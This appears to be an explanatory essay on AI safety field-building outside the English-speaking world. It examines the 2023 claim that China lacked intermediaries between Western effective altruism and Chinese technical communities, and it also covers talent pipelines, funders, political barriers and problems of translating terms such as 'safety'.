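# Building the AI safety field outside the English-speaking world: the shortage of intermediaries

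## AI safety field-building and the 2023 claim about missing intermediaries

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical problems, such as getting a model to do what its developers intend, and questions for government, such as which tests a company should have to pass before it releases a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, sorts the risks into malicious use (cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the loss of jobs. In the report, malfunctions include "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

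People disagree about how broadly to define AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, fits poorly with how people in the field think and talk. The choice of definition affects how large the field in China appears. China has produced thousands of AI safety papers under a broad definition, but an observer in 2023 guessed that 10 to 20 people there had jobs in the field under a narrow one that includes only work on catastrophic risk.

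### How the field became tied to effective altruism

Most of the narrow version's history happened in English. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research (work on making AI act in accordance with human values) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the subject into universities. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics thought it "very fringe" until quite recently. So the people who worried about AI safety built their own forums, training programmes and sources of money.

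Much of that money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. EA began with causes like malaria nets. Many of its members then took up longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now, and with it a concern for existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The academic study *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the circles interested in these ideas merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which it sustains through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Newcomers therefore tend to encounter the technical problems, the moral philosophy and the social scene at once.

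Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder. By Transformer's count it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, though its article criticises the circle around that funder.

In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 34.4% of the effective altruists surveyed lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom. London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two largest hubs, although most respondents lived outside any major hub. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, roughly half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. AI safety work is even more concentrated in London and the Bay Area, where people often hire people they know. Most of these recruiters would not know a gifted student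 in Wuhan. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that an acquaintance is much easier to take on than "a random person from the internet".

### Field-building and the pipeline

Field-building is the work of creating a research field, as distinct from doing the research. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* describes what is being built as "an intellectual community", and a country can have researchers on a topic who belong to no such community. Field-builders write courses, run fellowships and student groups, organise conferences, advise people on careers and make grants. Their main argument, given in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, is that someone who helps ten people into useful jobs earns a share of the credit for ten careers, which may well exceed what that person could do alone. 80,000 Hours is a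 career-advice organisation that does field-building itself, and Coefficient Giving funds it.

The field has grown. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations and estimates the staff of each, which gives about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. These totals are uncertain. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one small organisation, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety jobs. Either almost everyone in the field has taken a BlueDot course or, more likely, the BlueDot figure and the field totals use different definitions of the field.

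The pipeline is the series of steps from first hearing of AI safety, through training, to paid work in it. Roman, in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, divides it into four steps. People discover the subject, for example through a video, a blog or a friend. Some come to care enough to consider working on it full time, often after a conference or a retreat. They acquire skills, typically in a fellowship with a mentor, and then choose a job. People drop out at every step. Some viewers never learn where to go next, some rejected applicants give up, and some trainees move from fellowship to fellowship without settling anywhere. Roman acknowledges that the evidence for several of these losses is speculative. Nearly all the videos, blogs and forums on Roman's list are in English.

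There is somewhat better evidence on what helps people enter the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya reports a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving of 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. Asked without prompting for their four most important influences, 25% listed a university group, 20% listed 80,000 Hours and 12% listed EA conferences. Asya works on the team that funds these programmes, and the survey covered only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to. It can't show how many would have entered by another route. But it suggests what a student misses in a country with no such group on campus and no career adviser who speaks the local language.

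The later stages of the path into AI safety work are crowded even in the cities where the field is based. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3% and projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors. A shortage of experienced people is thus normal in AI safety, and anyone claiming that China or Brazil has a distinct problem would have to show that the shortage there is worse or different in kind.

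### What Lao Mein claimed

In April 2023, Lao Mein, a Chinese user of LessWrong, a web forum used by many alignment researchers, posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. The post mainly argued against Western optimism about a set of draft Chinese AI rules, and it discussed field-building only briefly. Chinese members of the effective altruism (EA) movement had been trying to build an AI safety field for five years or more, Lao Mein (2023) wrote, "and I see no field". The main reason Lao Mein could find was a lack of "people who can navigate both the Western EA sphere and the Chinese technical sphere". Such people are intermediaries, meaning that they are competent and trusted both in Western AI safety circles and in a local technical community, which consists of a country's machine learning researchers, engineers and students, along with their employers and universities.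 Lao Mein added that an altruistic case for alignment was bound to fail with Chinese audiences, and predicted that five more years of the same approach would change nothing.

Three claims are bundled together here:

- China has no AI safety field.
- Intermediaries are missing, and their absence is the main cause.
- Altruistic framing fails, framing being the reasons one offers an audience for caring about AI safety.

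The three claims can be true or false independently. Intermediaries could be rare even though a field grew up without them, in university departments that never dealt with EA. Altruistic appeals could fail without doing much damage, if researchers came for the salary or the intellectual interest. And if a field did exist in 2023 and Lao Mein overlooked it, there was no absence for the other two claims to explain.

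Lao Mein's evidence came mostly from looking through Chinese forums on EA, rationality and AI safety. Expatriates and people living abroad wrote most of the posts, usually in English, and largely repeated or translated Western ideas. Lao Mein knew of one significant organisation, Anyuan (Concordia AI in English), and it did only field-building. One group, CSAGI, did technical alignment research. Its founder, Zhu Xiaohu, was paying for everything personally and had not managed to work out how to get Western non-profit funding.

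CSAGI is the most concrete case in the discussion. A reply on the group's behalf confirmed that lack of money was slowing its work, and another comment reported that EA people in China had expressed interest in funding it. Lao Mein guessed that each side assumed the other would already have made contact. Perhaps nobody had introduced them, which an intermediary could have done. The potential funders were themselves part of the Chinese EA scene, so this gap was not between China and the West, and language can hardly explain it.

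A month later, in *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein's "best guess" was that 10 to 20 people had a job in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates and most of them members of the EA movement. Lao Mein put the number working on technical alignment at fewer than 10, and didn't list names or employers for either figure. In April Lao Mein had named the lack of intermediaries as the main cause, but the May follow-up doesn't mention them. It blames the distrust of altruism and proposes paying researchers well, which would not obviously produce intermediaries.

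Lao Mein disclosed a personal stake in the matter. The author had worked at smaller companies, had one semester of graduate study, planned to take online machine learning courses, and hoped to enter the field in China and later request funding. This doesn't make the account wrong, but it is one well-placed newcomer's view rather than a survey.

### The replies

One reader fairly complained that the April post had "~0 evidence" and asked for links, for instance to Chinese newspapers. When asked about the forums, Lao Mein conceded that the ones on the Tianxia site were invitation-only and mostly expatriate, and that finding native Chinese discussions would take more digging. This weakens the claim that no field existed more than anything else in the thread does, because a search of those forums would mainly find expatriates.

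Later counts also miss Chinese groups. The technical list in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has 70 entries, including one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. A commenter from Russell's centre at Berkeley objected that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly call themselves AI safety groups. The list dates Yang's group to 2022, a year before Lao Mein could find only one technical team in the country.

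Publication counts suggest a much larger field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page records 6,772 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation, against 11,829 for the United States. But these counts define safety broadly. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the Georgetown researchers behind an earlier count from the same database deliberately looked beyond existential risk. Chinese output also grew by 365% over the period, so many of the articles may have appeared after Lao Mein's post. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* finds that Chinese authors are second to Americans in safety research, but less prominent there than in AI research overall. The thousands of articles are compatible with there being a dozen or so jobs if the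 articles concern reliability or bias and the jobs concern catastrophic risk.

An emigrant who had not lived in China since 2015 disputed the picture of Chinese values. This commenter wrote that many young people there cared about altruism and equality, and that a Chinese magazine's recent interview with the commenter about AI safety had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. Those numbers don't show that readers would change careers. The emigrant did agree with Lao Mein that the shortage of intermediaries was a major bottleneck. Someone who seemed to know the effort from inside also agreed, in effect, describing a team of about ten people, of varying degrees of Chinese background, working for a few years with too little money and far too few colleagues. If that is right, the failure is weak evidence about the method, because the team was so small for a country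 of China's size.

These commenters belonged to the same small community as Lao Mein, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent observations would be. Ideas may also have been getting through by other routes. A writer who had co-authored an article on existential risk from AI for a Chinese academic newspaper said in the thread that the invitation came after a piece in *Time*.

Another commenter on the May post attributed the lack of activity "almost entirely" to the language barrier, and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once somebody presented the arguments competently. Lao Mein replied that no sensible politician would trust a short online argument over the country's own experts. Neither offered data, but the disagreement matters in practice because it is much easier to get a translation than to find a person whom both communities trust.

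### What would count for or against each part

The claim that China had no field would be false if, by spring 2023, Chinese universities, institutes or companies had been paying a handful of groups, year after year, to work on serious risks from advanced AI, and those groups had Chinese leaders and students of their own. Articles that merely fall under a broad label would not refute the claim. A new official body would not prove much either without researchers behind it. China has since launched one, an association that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The prediction runs to April 2028 and applies only if field-builders carry on as before, so growth that came from a change of course would not test it.

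The claim about intermediaries is harder to test, because almost any failure can be blamed afterwards on the lack of the right person. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, so there were people able to work in both technical communities. If anything was scarce, it was people whom Western AI safety funders and organisations also knew and trusted. The claim would be stronger if there were more cases like CSAGI, in which a willing funder and a willing researcher never met, or if growth began soon after such an intermediary arrived. It would be weaker if a field grew with little help from Western networks, or if a country with plenty of intermediaries still stalled for lack of jobs.

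Testing the commenter's claim that the language barrier is to blame requires comparing countries. The claim would be largely right if good translations alone brought in researchers, but much weaker if places where most researchers read English easily had just as much trouble attracting them.

Low interest in an altruistic pitch proves nothing by itself, because most people in most countries don't change careers for the good of humanity. Lao Mein's case would be stronger if similar Chinese researchers turned down an altruistic appeal but responded when someone presented the same problem as interesting engineering or a good job. Even then, it would be unclear whether they disliked altruism itself or only the effective altruism movement. Researchers who joined because of the moral argument and stayed would be evidence against Lao Mein's claim.

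## What intermediaries do and why so few people can do it

Intermediaries explain research problems in local terms, tell funders which local people are good, tell local people which opportunities are real, judge research, and spot political danger. If China lacked intermediaries in 2023, this work was going undone there. The tasks call for different skills, and few people have all of them.

### The work, task by task

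An engineer in Hangzhou who builds recommendation systems may have seen a model increase clicks while users grew less happy with the product. This is a small case of a central alignment problem, in which a system pursues the measure its designers gave it and misses what they wanted. An intermediary would start from this example when explaining alignment to the engineer. Someone who knows only the Western literature is more likely to start from superintelligence, and the engineer may well dismiss the subject as science fiction.

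Explaining the risks to officials is harder, because even specialists disagree about why Chinese audiences find some arguments unconvincing. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Americans who want to make AI risk vivid quickly turn to the example of terrorists with bioweapons, and that people in China have been more sceptical of this danger. His "half-baked" explanation was that China doesn't see itself as a target of foreign terrorist groups. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the US National Security Council, disagreed, because the Communist Party constantly plans for the worst. He thought the lack of concern came from assumptions about how much AI adds to existing capabilities. A field-builder should choose another example if Sheehan is right, but better evidence about what the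 models can do might be enough if Gewirtz is. A newcomer to China would have to guess which explanation is correct.

Funders need someone to tell them which local people are good. According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 recruitment page, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, each grantmaker on its catastrophic-risk teams is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. Someone with that workload can't call people in Wuhan to find out whether an applicant's supervisor is good. An intermediary may already know, or know whom to ask. Without one, the money tends to go to applicants who write fluent English and share an acquaintance with the funder, or it isn't granted at all. CSAGI, the alignment group described in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, may be self-funded for this reason.

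Local people need the same service in reverse, because they can't easily tell from a distance which Western opportunities are real. Even insiders misread the adverts. In May 2026 the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for applicants. One commenter complained that EA organisations plead for people, then turn away thousands who have worked hard on their applications. The team head replied that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, and gave four colleagues as examples. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. A student in Chengdu with no contacts in the field has no way of learning this, and may waste weeks on a hopeless application or, after a refusal or two, tell friends not to bother.

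Judging the quality of research takes a working researcher. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* lists Chinese laboratories that now publish on the risks of advanced systems, including the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a group at Peking University. Their ideas are often close to those of Western safety organisations, but that is a poor guide to quality, because a group can use the same vocabulary in thin work, and strong work on formal verification (mathematical proof that a program behaves as intended) may never mention "alignment". Without someone who can tell the difference, funders rely on citation counts or on whether a proposal sounds familiar. Local professors notice this and have little reason to value the approval of people who can't assess their work.

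Political danger is the hardest thing to learn from a document. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* warns that the Chinese state is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek grassroots change, and that a blacklisting is nearly irreversible. Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in Australia, wrote on the EA Forum that the government closely watches recruitment by foreign social movements. Wang's evidence was ten years old and came from missionary friends, who said the police monitored and sometimes harassed meetings of under 20 people. Wang couldn't say whether this still happened or would apply to EA. An intermediary with current local knowledge could make a better guess. Without one, a careless event can make work harder for everyone who comes later, or an organisation frightened by stories like Wang's may do nothing at all, even where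 no official would have objected.

### Structural holes and double loyalties

The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gap between two groups whose members talk mostly among themselves a "structural hole". People inside a group come to think alike, Burt argues, so anyone with contacts in several groups hears about more options, and sooner. At the simplest level, an intermediary makes each side aware of the other's interests and difficulties. A more ambitious intermediary carries a useful practice across, or combines ideas from both sides into something new. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), Burt tested the argument on 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked each for one idea to improve it, and two senior managers rated the 455 replies without seeing the names. On a five-point scale, ideas from the third of managers with the most open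 networks averaged 2.4, against 1.5 for the third with the most closed. Both judges dismissed 14% of the ideas in the open group and 43% in the closed one. Once Burt controlled for networks, neither rank nor education predicted the value of an idea.

Burt studied one company at one moment, and people with good ideas may attract more contacts. He concedes that a network can't cause anything by itself. The managers also had a common employer that rewarded them for linking groups, which people in AI safety lack. Even so, only 15 of the 514 connections Burt counted among the 89 most senior people joined different business units. Such gaps should be wider between a Chinese university and a Californian foundation, because nobody is in charge of both. Senior managers with open networks earned more than their peers, but Burt found no such gain in the two lowest ranks. This is also discouraging, because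 field-builders mostly recruit students and recent graduates.

The advantage may not hold in China. Xiao and Tsui (2007), in *When brokers may not work*, repeated the test in four Chinese high-tech companies and found that employees whose contacts did not know one another tended to have worse careers. The penalty was largest in firms with a strong culture of mutual commitment, where the people who did well were those who introduced their contacts to each other. The study covers pay and bonuses inside companies, so it is only weak evidence of how a Chinese research community would treat an intermediary. Still, it suggests that someone who introduces people and then steps back will probably fare better than someone who insists on carrying every message.

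The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied a case closer to AI safety, the spread of human rights ideas about violence against women. For *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), Merry observed United Nations meetings and did fieldwork in Fiji, India, China, Hong Kong and Hawaii. The ideas took hold where local activists, lawyers and charity workers recast them. In Hong Kong, village women barred by custom from inheriting land first complained about particular relatives, and activists helped them restate these grievances as complaints about sex discrimination. These intermediaries had some power, because each side depended on them for knowledge of the other. They were also vulnerable, because foreign donors could suspect them of diluting the ideas and neighbours could suspect them of working for foreigners. Merry's ethnographic evidence explains how this distrust arises but can't show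 how common it is or how many people gave up because of it.

Burt's managers and Merry's activists did similar work, but the managers answered to the same leadership, which could see the benefit and pay for it, while the activists worked between groups that had reasons to suspect each other. China's dealings with Western AI safety organisations look more like the activists' situation, so intermediaries there will probably fare worse than Burt's managers did.

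### From 10,000 researchers to two

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how a large technical community can contain almost no intermediaries. Suppose a country has 10,000 machine learning researchers, and a researcher must pass four filters to become an intermediary.

| Filter | Share who pass | People left | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works easily in English | 30% | 3,000 | Language teaching, study abroad |
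| Knows the AI safety literature | 2% | 60 | Courses, reading groups, university teaching |
| Has a name that funders recognise | 20% | 12 | Conferences, visiting placements, local grantmakers |
| Wants the job | 20% | 2.4 | Secure posts, better pay, a career afterwards |

In one line, 10,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 2.4, or about two people.

Doubling any one of the four shares doubles the result, so where to start depends on the cost of raising each share and how much it can rise. If every researcher in the country worked easily in English, the total would reach only 8. Raising knowledge of the literature from 2% to 10% would bring it to 12 if the later shares stayed the same, but they might not. A new course could produce hundreds of graduates whom no funder has met, which would raise the second share and lower the third.

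Translation would add more researchers than intermediaries. A good Chinese textbook would let people learn about AI safety without strong English, which might help the field a great deal, but they would still struggle to deal with a funder in San Francisco.

Multiplying the shares gives the right answer only if each one describes the people who passed the filters before it. Nobody has such figures, so people guess each share by thinking of a typical researcher. The product then comes out too low because the filters overlap. Suppose 2% of *all* the researchers, or 200 people, know the literature. Multiplying by the 30% who work easily in English leaves 60. But most of the literature is in English, so nearly all of the 200 must already read English well. If they can all work in it too, the final answer is 8.

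Studying abroad increases the overlap. A doctoral student at Berkeley writes English every day, may work near alignment researchers, and has a fair chance of meeting a funder at a conference. One scholarship can therefore make three filters easier to pass. It may make the last one harder, because the same student will also have offers from Californian companies, which make an insecure post at home less attractive. So overlap increases the number of people who could do the work more than the number who will.

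The calculation also ignores whether the local technical community trusts the person, which is half of the definition of an intermediary. Someone who left at 22 and came back at 30 may know fewer people in Beijing than in Berkeley. But it misses some possible intermediaries too, because it counts only local researchers and not emigrants or foreigners who have learned the language.

Whether two intermediaries are too few depends on how much each can do. A young field with thirty active researchers might manage with two, but it would lose half its intermediary capacity if one took a job elsewhere.

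### Evidence that they are scarce

80,000 Hours has been advertising for such people since 2018, when *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018) proposed adding "China specialists" to the organisation's list of priority careers. (Tse later founded the field-building group Concordia AI.) According to the guide, which 80,000 Hours has since updated, EA organisations "struggle to find people" who combine a deep knowledge of EA with knowledge of China. By its estimate, they need 10 or more such people within a few years, each with at least three years of study or residence, and about four of them working on AI. To get that many, 30 or more would have to try the path seriously.

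Part of this shortage came from how 80,000 Hours defined the job. Its guide requires connections and trust inside the EA community, because EA organisations would otherwise find it hard to use a person's judgement about China. A professor at Tsinghua with a dozen American co-authors would not have qualified without those connections. The requirement is practical, but some of the shortage would disappear if Western organisations learned to trust people outside their own movement.

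80,000 Hours guesses on its newer career page that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full time on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them work on coordination between China and the West. Together, these two guesses imply fewer than 100 people as of 2021. This group is wider than the 10 specialists of the 2018 guide, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how fast the supply grew. gpcn, an EA Forum account that recruits for China-related outreach, reports that the group of people on such paths has grown since 2018 but gives no figure.

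The time needed to acquire the skills is better documented. 80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese takes a native English speaker about four times as long to learn as most European languages. Conversational fluency takes 6 to 18 months of full-time study, and written Chinese for business takes at least several years. Fifteen scholars who work on China described other difficulties in interviews with members of the EA movement. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks, nearly all in Europe. Most thought Mandarin important, though they disagreed about how much of it a researcher needs. One said machine translation helped with skimming, but a reader still had to notice when a familiar term meant something different in Chinese. Another spent the first six months of a year's fieldwork getting access to people and did no interviews in that time. Several described having to choose between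 learning about China and mastering the methods of a discipline, because few people have time for both.

One of the fifteen interviewees argued that a foreigner will never have the connections that Chinese students form over four years in a shared dormitory. Another, trained in the West like many Chinese professors, said that Chinese scholars understand Western thinking far better than Western scholars understand theirs. Both remarks suggest that Chinese researchers who have spent time abroad could become intermediaries sooner than Westerners who take up Mandarin. The interviewers found most of the fifteen through their own contacts, and the fifteen worked in fields such as history, law and politics. The interviewees' accounts are good evidence of how hard the skills are to acquire, but they don't show how many people in AI have them.

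By 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was recruiting too. "Right now, our biggest constraint is people, not funding," it told applicants that spring. One of the posts was for a China specialist to find ways to support Chinese contributions to AI safety and useful cooperation with the West. ChinaTalk shared the advert with its readers. Applicants needed fluent Mandarin and a strong background in China studies. The head of the AI governance team said in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a specialist post like this one more or less requires several years of work experience. The funder extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied.

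That shortfall was for the whole round, which also covered American policy, information security and biosecurity, so it doesn't show that China specialists were scarcer than anyone else. Coefficient Giving also says it often hires fewer people in a round than it planned. In the advert, the funder asked for expertise in Chinese politics, business or recent history, but not in machine learning. Whoever got the job could advise on political danger and on which institutions matter, but might need help telling a good alignment paper from a weak one.

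All this evidence comes from closely connected people and organisations. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, and the people who ran the interviews belonged to the same movement. Their agreement shows that Western AI safety organisations want more people who know China and have had trouble finding them. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese researchers feel a shortage of intermediaries.

### What keeps people out

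Anyone who passes the first three filters has other options, most of which pay better. According to 80,000 Hours, a person working on coordination between China and the West can make a difference only if they are in the right place when key decisions come up and have the judgement to improve them. AI also has to turn out to matter as much as people fear, and the coordination problem has to be solvable but not one that would be solved anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks this combination is somewhat unlikely, so it expects the median person on this path to have little impact. It still recommends the path to some people, for the small chance of a very large effect and for the fallback jobs that knowledge of China opens up. This is a reasonable bet for someone with savings and a foreign passport, but a harder one for a graduate in Wuhan whose parents expect a salary.

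People who have the skills may still not find a job. 80,000 Hours doesn't know how many full-time staff the specialist research groups can hire to work on China, and suggests volunteering or contract work for people those groups can't hire. Translators may also have to volunteer or work on contract.

Reputation is another difficulty, because work that earns respect in one community can count against a person in the other. A few years at DeepSeek or on Alibaba's Qwen team would impress Chinese engineers. But in *AI Safety in China*, Lao Mein complained that EA has "vague purity tests", with safety organisations wanting only people who will never work on making AI more capable. Lao Mein wrote that Chinese researchers find this "extremely repugnant". Not every safety organisation applies such a test, and 80,000 Hours suggests jobs at Chinese AI companies, with warnings about the harm those jobs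 might do. But a young engineer can't easily find out which employers will hold such a job against them.

EA's social life is a further obstacle, one that its members may not notice. Wang, who has lived in the West for about half a lifetime, wrote that the line between professional and personal life in EA is "extremely blurred". People share gossip, opportunities and introductions at house parties, on hikes and over games of Dungeons & Dragons. Those who don't enjoy these things, or who don't want to give up the meat dishes they grew up with, miss the conversations in which others hear about jobs. Wang also found the crowd argumentative and fonder of talking than of listening, which is tiring in a second language. This is one person's experience, and Wang notes that homogeneous groups everywhere shut people out in similar ways. Being shut out matters more in AI safety because recruiters there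 rely so heavily on people they know. Would-be intermediaries have to spend evenings on friendships that don't improve their standing at home. Organisations could remove some of this burden at little expense by advertising every post and judging applicants on samples of their work.

Governments on both sides add obstacles that no funder can remove. 80,000 Hours reports that US authorities now scrutinize Chinese researchers' backgrounds more closely, and that since September 2020 Britain has required security vetting for students from China and certain other countries who want to do postgraduate work in AI. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals can make it harder to get an American security clearance. Some people told 80,000 Hours that even visiting China might rule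 a person out of certain Western government jobs. But the Boren Awards, which train future US federal employees, list China among their preferred destinations.

China has similar barriers. More than six months of study abroad may disqualify a citizen from some public posts, such as those in the police. University departments and think tanks that advise the government tend to want Chinese citizens. In March 2021, during a dispute with European governments over sanctions on Chinese officials, China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country. The sanctions barred the institute's staff, who had spent their careers learning about China, from travelling there.

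US trade restrictions can make it harder for intermediaries to work with both Chinese and American organisations. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence combines technical work on AI risks with conferences that promote international cooperation on safety, so it would be a natural place for an intermediary to work. But it is one of the Chinese organisations under US trade restrictions, and 80,000 Hours warns that a job there could limit a person's later work with American partners.

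The fifteen scholars had felt pressure from both directions, much as Merry's activists had. Some said they would lose access to China if they criticised it too harshly. One complained that people in the West dismiss scholars as apologists if they don't call everything in China bad, and another said a book editor had pushed for a more critical chapter than the evidence supported. Others thought the talk of self-censorship was exaggerated and pointed to the critical work in academic journals. They also disagreed about the limits, which one scholar considered perfectly clear. A Chinese national with family in the country has more to lose from misjudging those limits than a Dutch professor does.

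The best-qualified people often suffer most from this suspicion. Years of study abroad, many foreign friends and a job at a well-known Chinese laboratory make someone useful as an intermediary, but they also draw questions from security officers. A Brazilian or Japanese researcher with a comparable background would face much less suspicion. If political suspicion were the main cause of the shortage, intermediaries should be noticeably easier to find in São Paulo or Tokyo than in Beijing.

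## Translating AI safety ideas into other languages

Translation seems to be a cheap way around the shortage of intermediaries, since a funder can hire a translator for any large language within days and textbooks can be distributed without visas or security clearances. It is less clear whether translated texts bring people into a field, and members of the EA movement have argued about this since 2018. Most of the texts they translated introduce EA as a whole and cover AI safety as one topic among several, so there is little evidence about AI safety alone.

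### Todd's argument for waiting

In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that the movement should put off most translation, and wait longest with Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. Todd spoke basic Chinese, had lived in China for almost a year and had helped promote effective altruism in the West, where early mistakes had proved hard to undo. Many people still believed that 80,000 Hours mainly advised taking a well-paid job and giving the money away, although the organisation had repeatedly said that other careers usually do more good. Todd called this "lock in", which happens because websites and press articles stay around for years and first impressions are hard to change. A clumsy start could do more harm in China than elsewhere because of the risk of government censorship.

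Todd did not want to use old books to introduce EA to countries that had no material on it. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction by the philosopher William MacAskill, concentrates on donations and global health, but by 2018 Todd thought careers and catastrophic risks mattered more.

Todd's alternative was to begin with personal contacts: friends, existing members who spoke the language, and the people they knew. Organisers would start writing only once they had a community of about 100, and would test their drafts on those people first. Public releases would come last, with books and podcasts ahead of short articles. Todd reasoned that someone who puts in ten times the effort of a casual supporter, and works ten times as effectively, has 100 times the impact. The figures are illustrative, but this is why Todd would rather find one committed person than a crowd of readers.

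Under Todd's plan, the eventual texts would be original works rather than translations. Todd asked what MacAskill would have written if MacAskill had been Chinese, and suggested quoting Mozi, who wrote about "universal concern" around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Only someone who knows both Chinese culture and Western EA could write such a book, so the plan depends on intermediaries, and Todd advised waiting until some appeared.

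### Words that change meaning

Some of the difficulty lies in single terms, which can carry associations that dictionaries don't list. One possible Chinese rendering of "existential risk" is 生存危机 (*shengcun weiji*, "survival crisis"). It differs by one character from 生化危机 (*shenghua weiji*), the Chinese title of the zombie game *Resident Evil*, so a professor who uses the term with officials may remind them of the game. According to Todd, the early translation of "effective altruism", 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and rather like a political ideology.

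The word "safety" causes more trouble, because Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"), explains the distinction that gets lost. Put simply, safety is about whether a system harms the world around it, and security is about whether something in the world harms the system. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English speakers could see that its priorities had moved, but in Chinese both names contain *anquan*. "Safety-security co-assurance", which means checking the two properties together, becomes something like "*anquan-anquan* co-assurance".

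Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker who slipped in a malicious software update would defeat that argument. If the documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may recheck the hazard analysis and never ask how the company protects its updates. Zhao doesn't count how often such mistakes happen, and accepts that Chinese researchers know safety and security are different. Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保) for security in new papers and textbooks, while keeping the names of existing laws and standards.

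Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as German does with *Sicherheit* and Spanish with *seguridad*. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes English as one of the few languages that separate the two ideas. Official usage makes the Chinese term harder to translate. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security would count as unsafe in freer societies. So a Chinese official who promises to improve AI *anquan* could mean preventing loss of control, stopping hackers, or censoring output that the Party dislikes. "Safety" would be a correct dictionary translation in each case, but readers couldn't tell from it which the official meant.

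### The replies to Todd

In reply, David Moss pointed out that most of Todd's reasons concerned publicity rather than translation. 80,000 Hours, for example, had acquired its unwanted reputation in English. The group leaders Moss knew wanted a few texts to discuss with their members, and he doubted that a group could grow to 100 people with nothing to read in its own language. Todd admitted that he had conflated translation with publicity, but said that in practice people tended to translate a book and release it, or to put up a website.

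A second objection is that the intended readers already know English. A Chinese reader of Todd's essay expected the first recruits to be students at elite universities and urban professionals, who would have no trouble reading English. The same reader also thought that ideas rarely stick without written material, and had no strong opinion either way. If the recruits do read English easily, translation adds little, but delaying it wouldn't keep them from the emphasis on charity in *Doing Good Better*, which they can already read in English.

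An organiser of the Czech EA group objected that telling newcomers to build connections first asks a lot of them. Attending one EA conference in Oxford would have cost more than a month's disposable income on an academic salary in Prague, and English speakers tend to judge people's intelligence by how well they speak English. The organiser warned that newcomers who have to wait too long will put their energy into something else. Todd answered that the Czech founders had largely done what the essay recommended, because several had already spent time in English-speaking EA or rationalist circles.

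Waiting to translate an idea also leaves other writers to introduce it. In 2022, a German who searched the web for "Longtermism" found two articles in major newspapers that portrayed it as remote from reality and possibly dangerous. No one who held the view had explained it in German, so readers had no easy way to judge whether the journalists were right.

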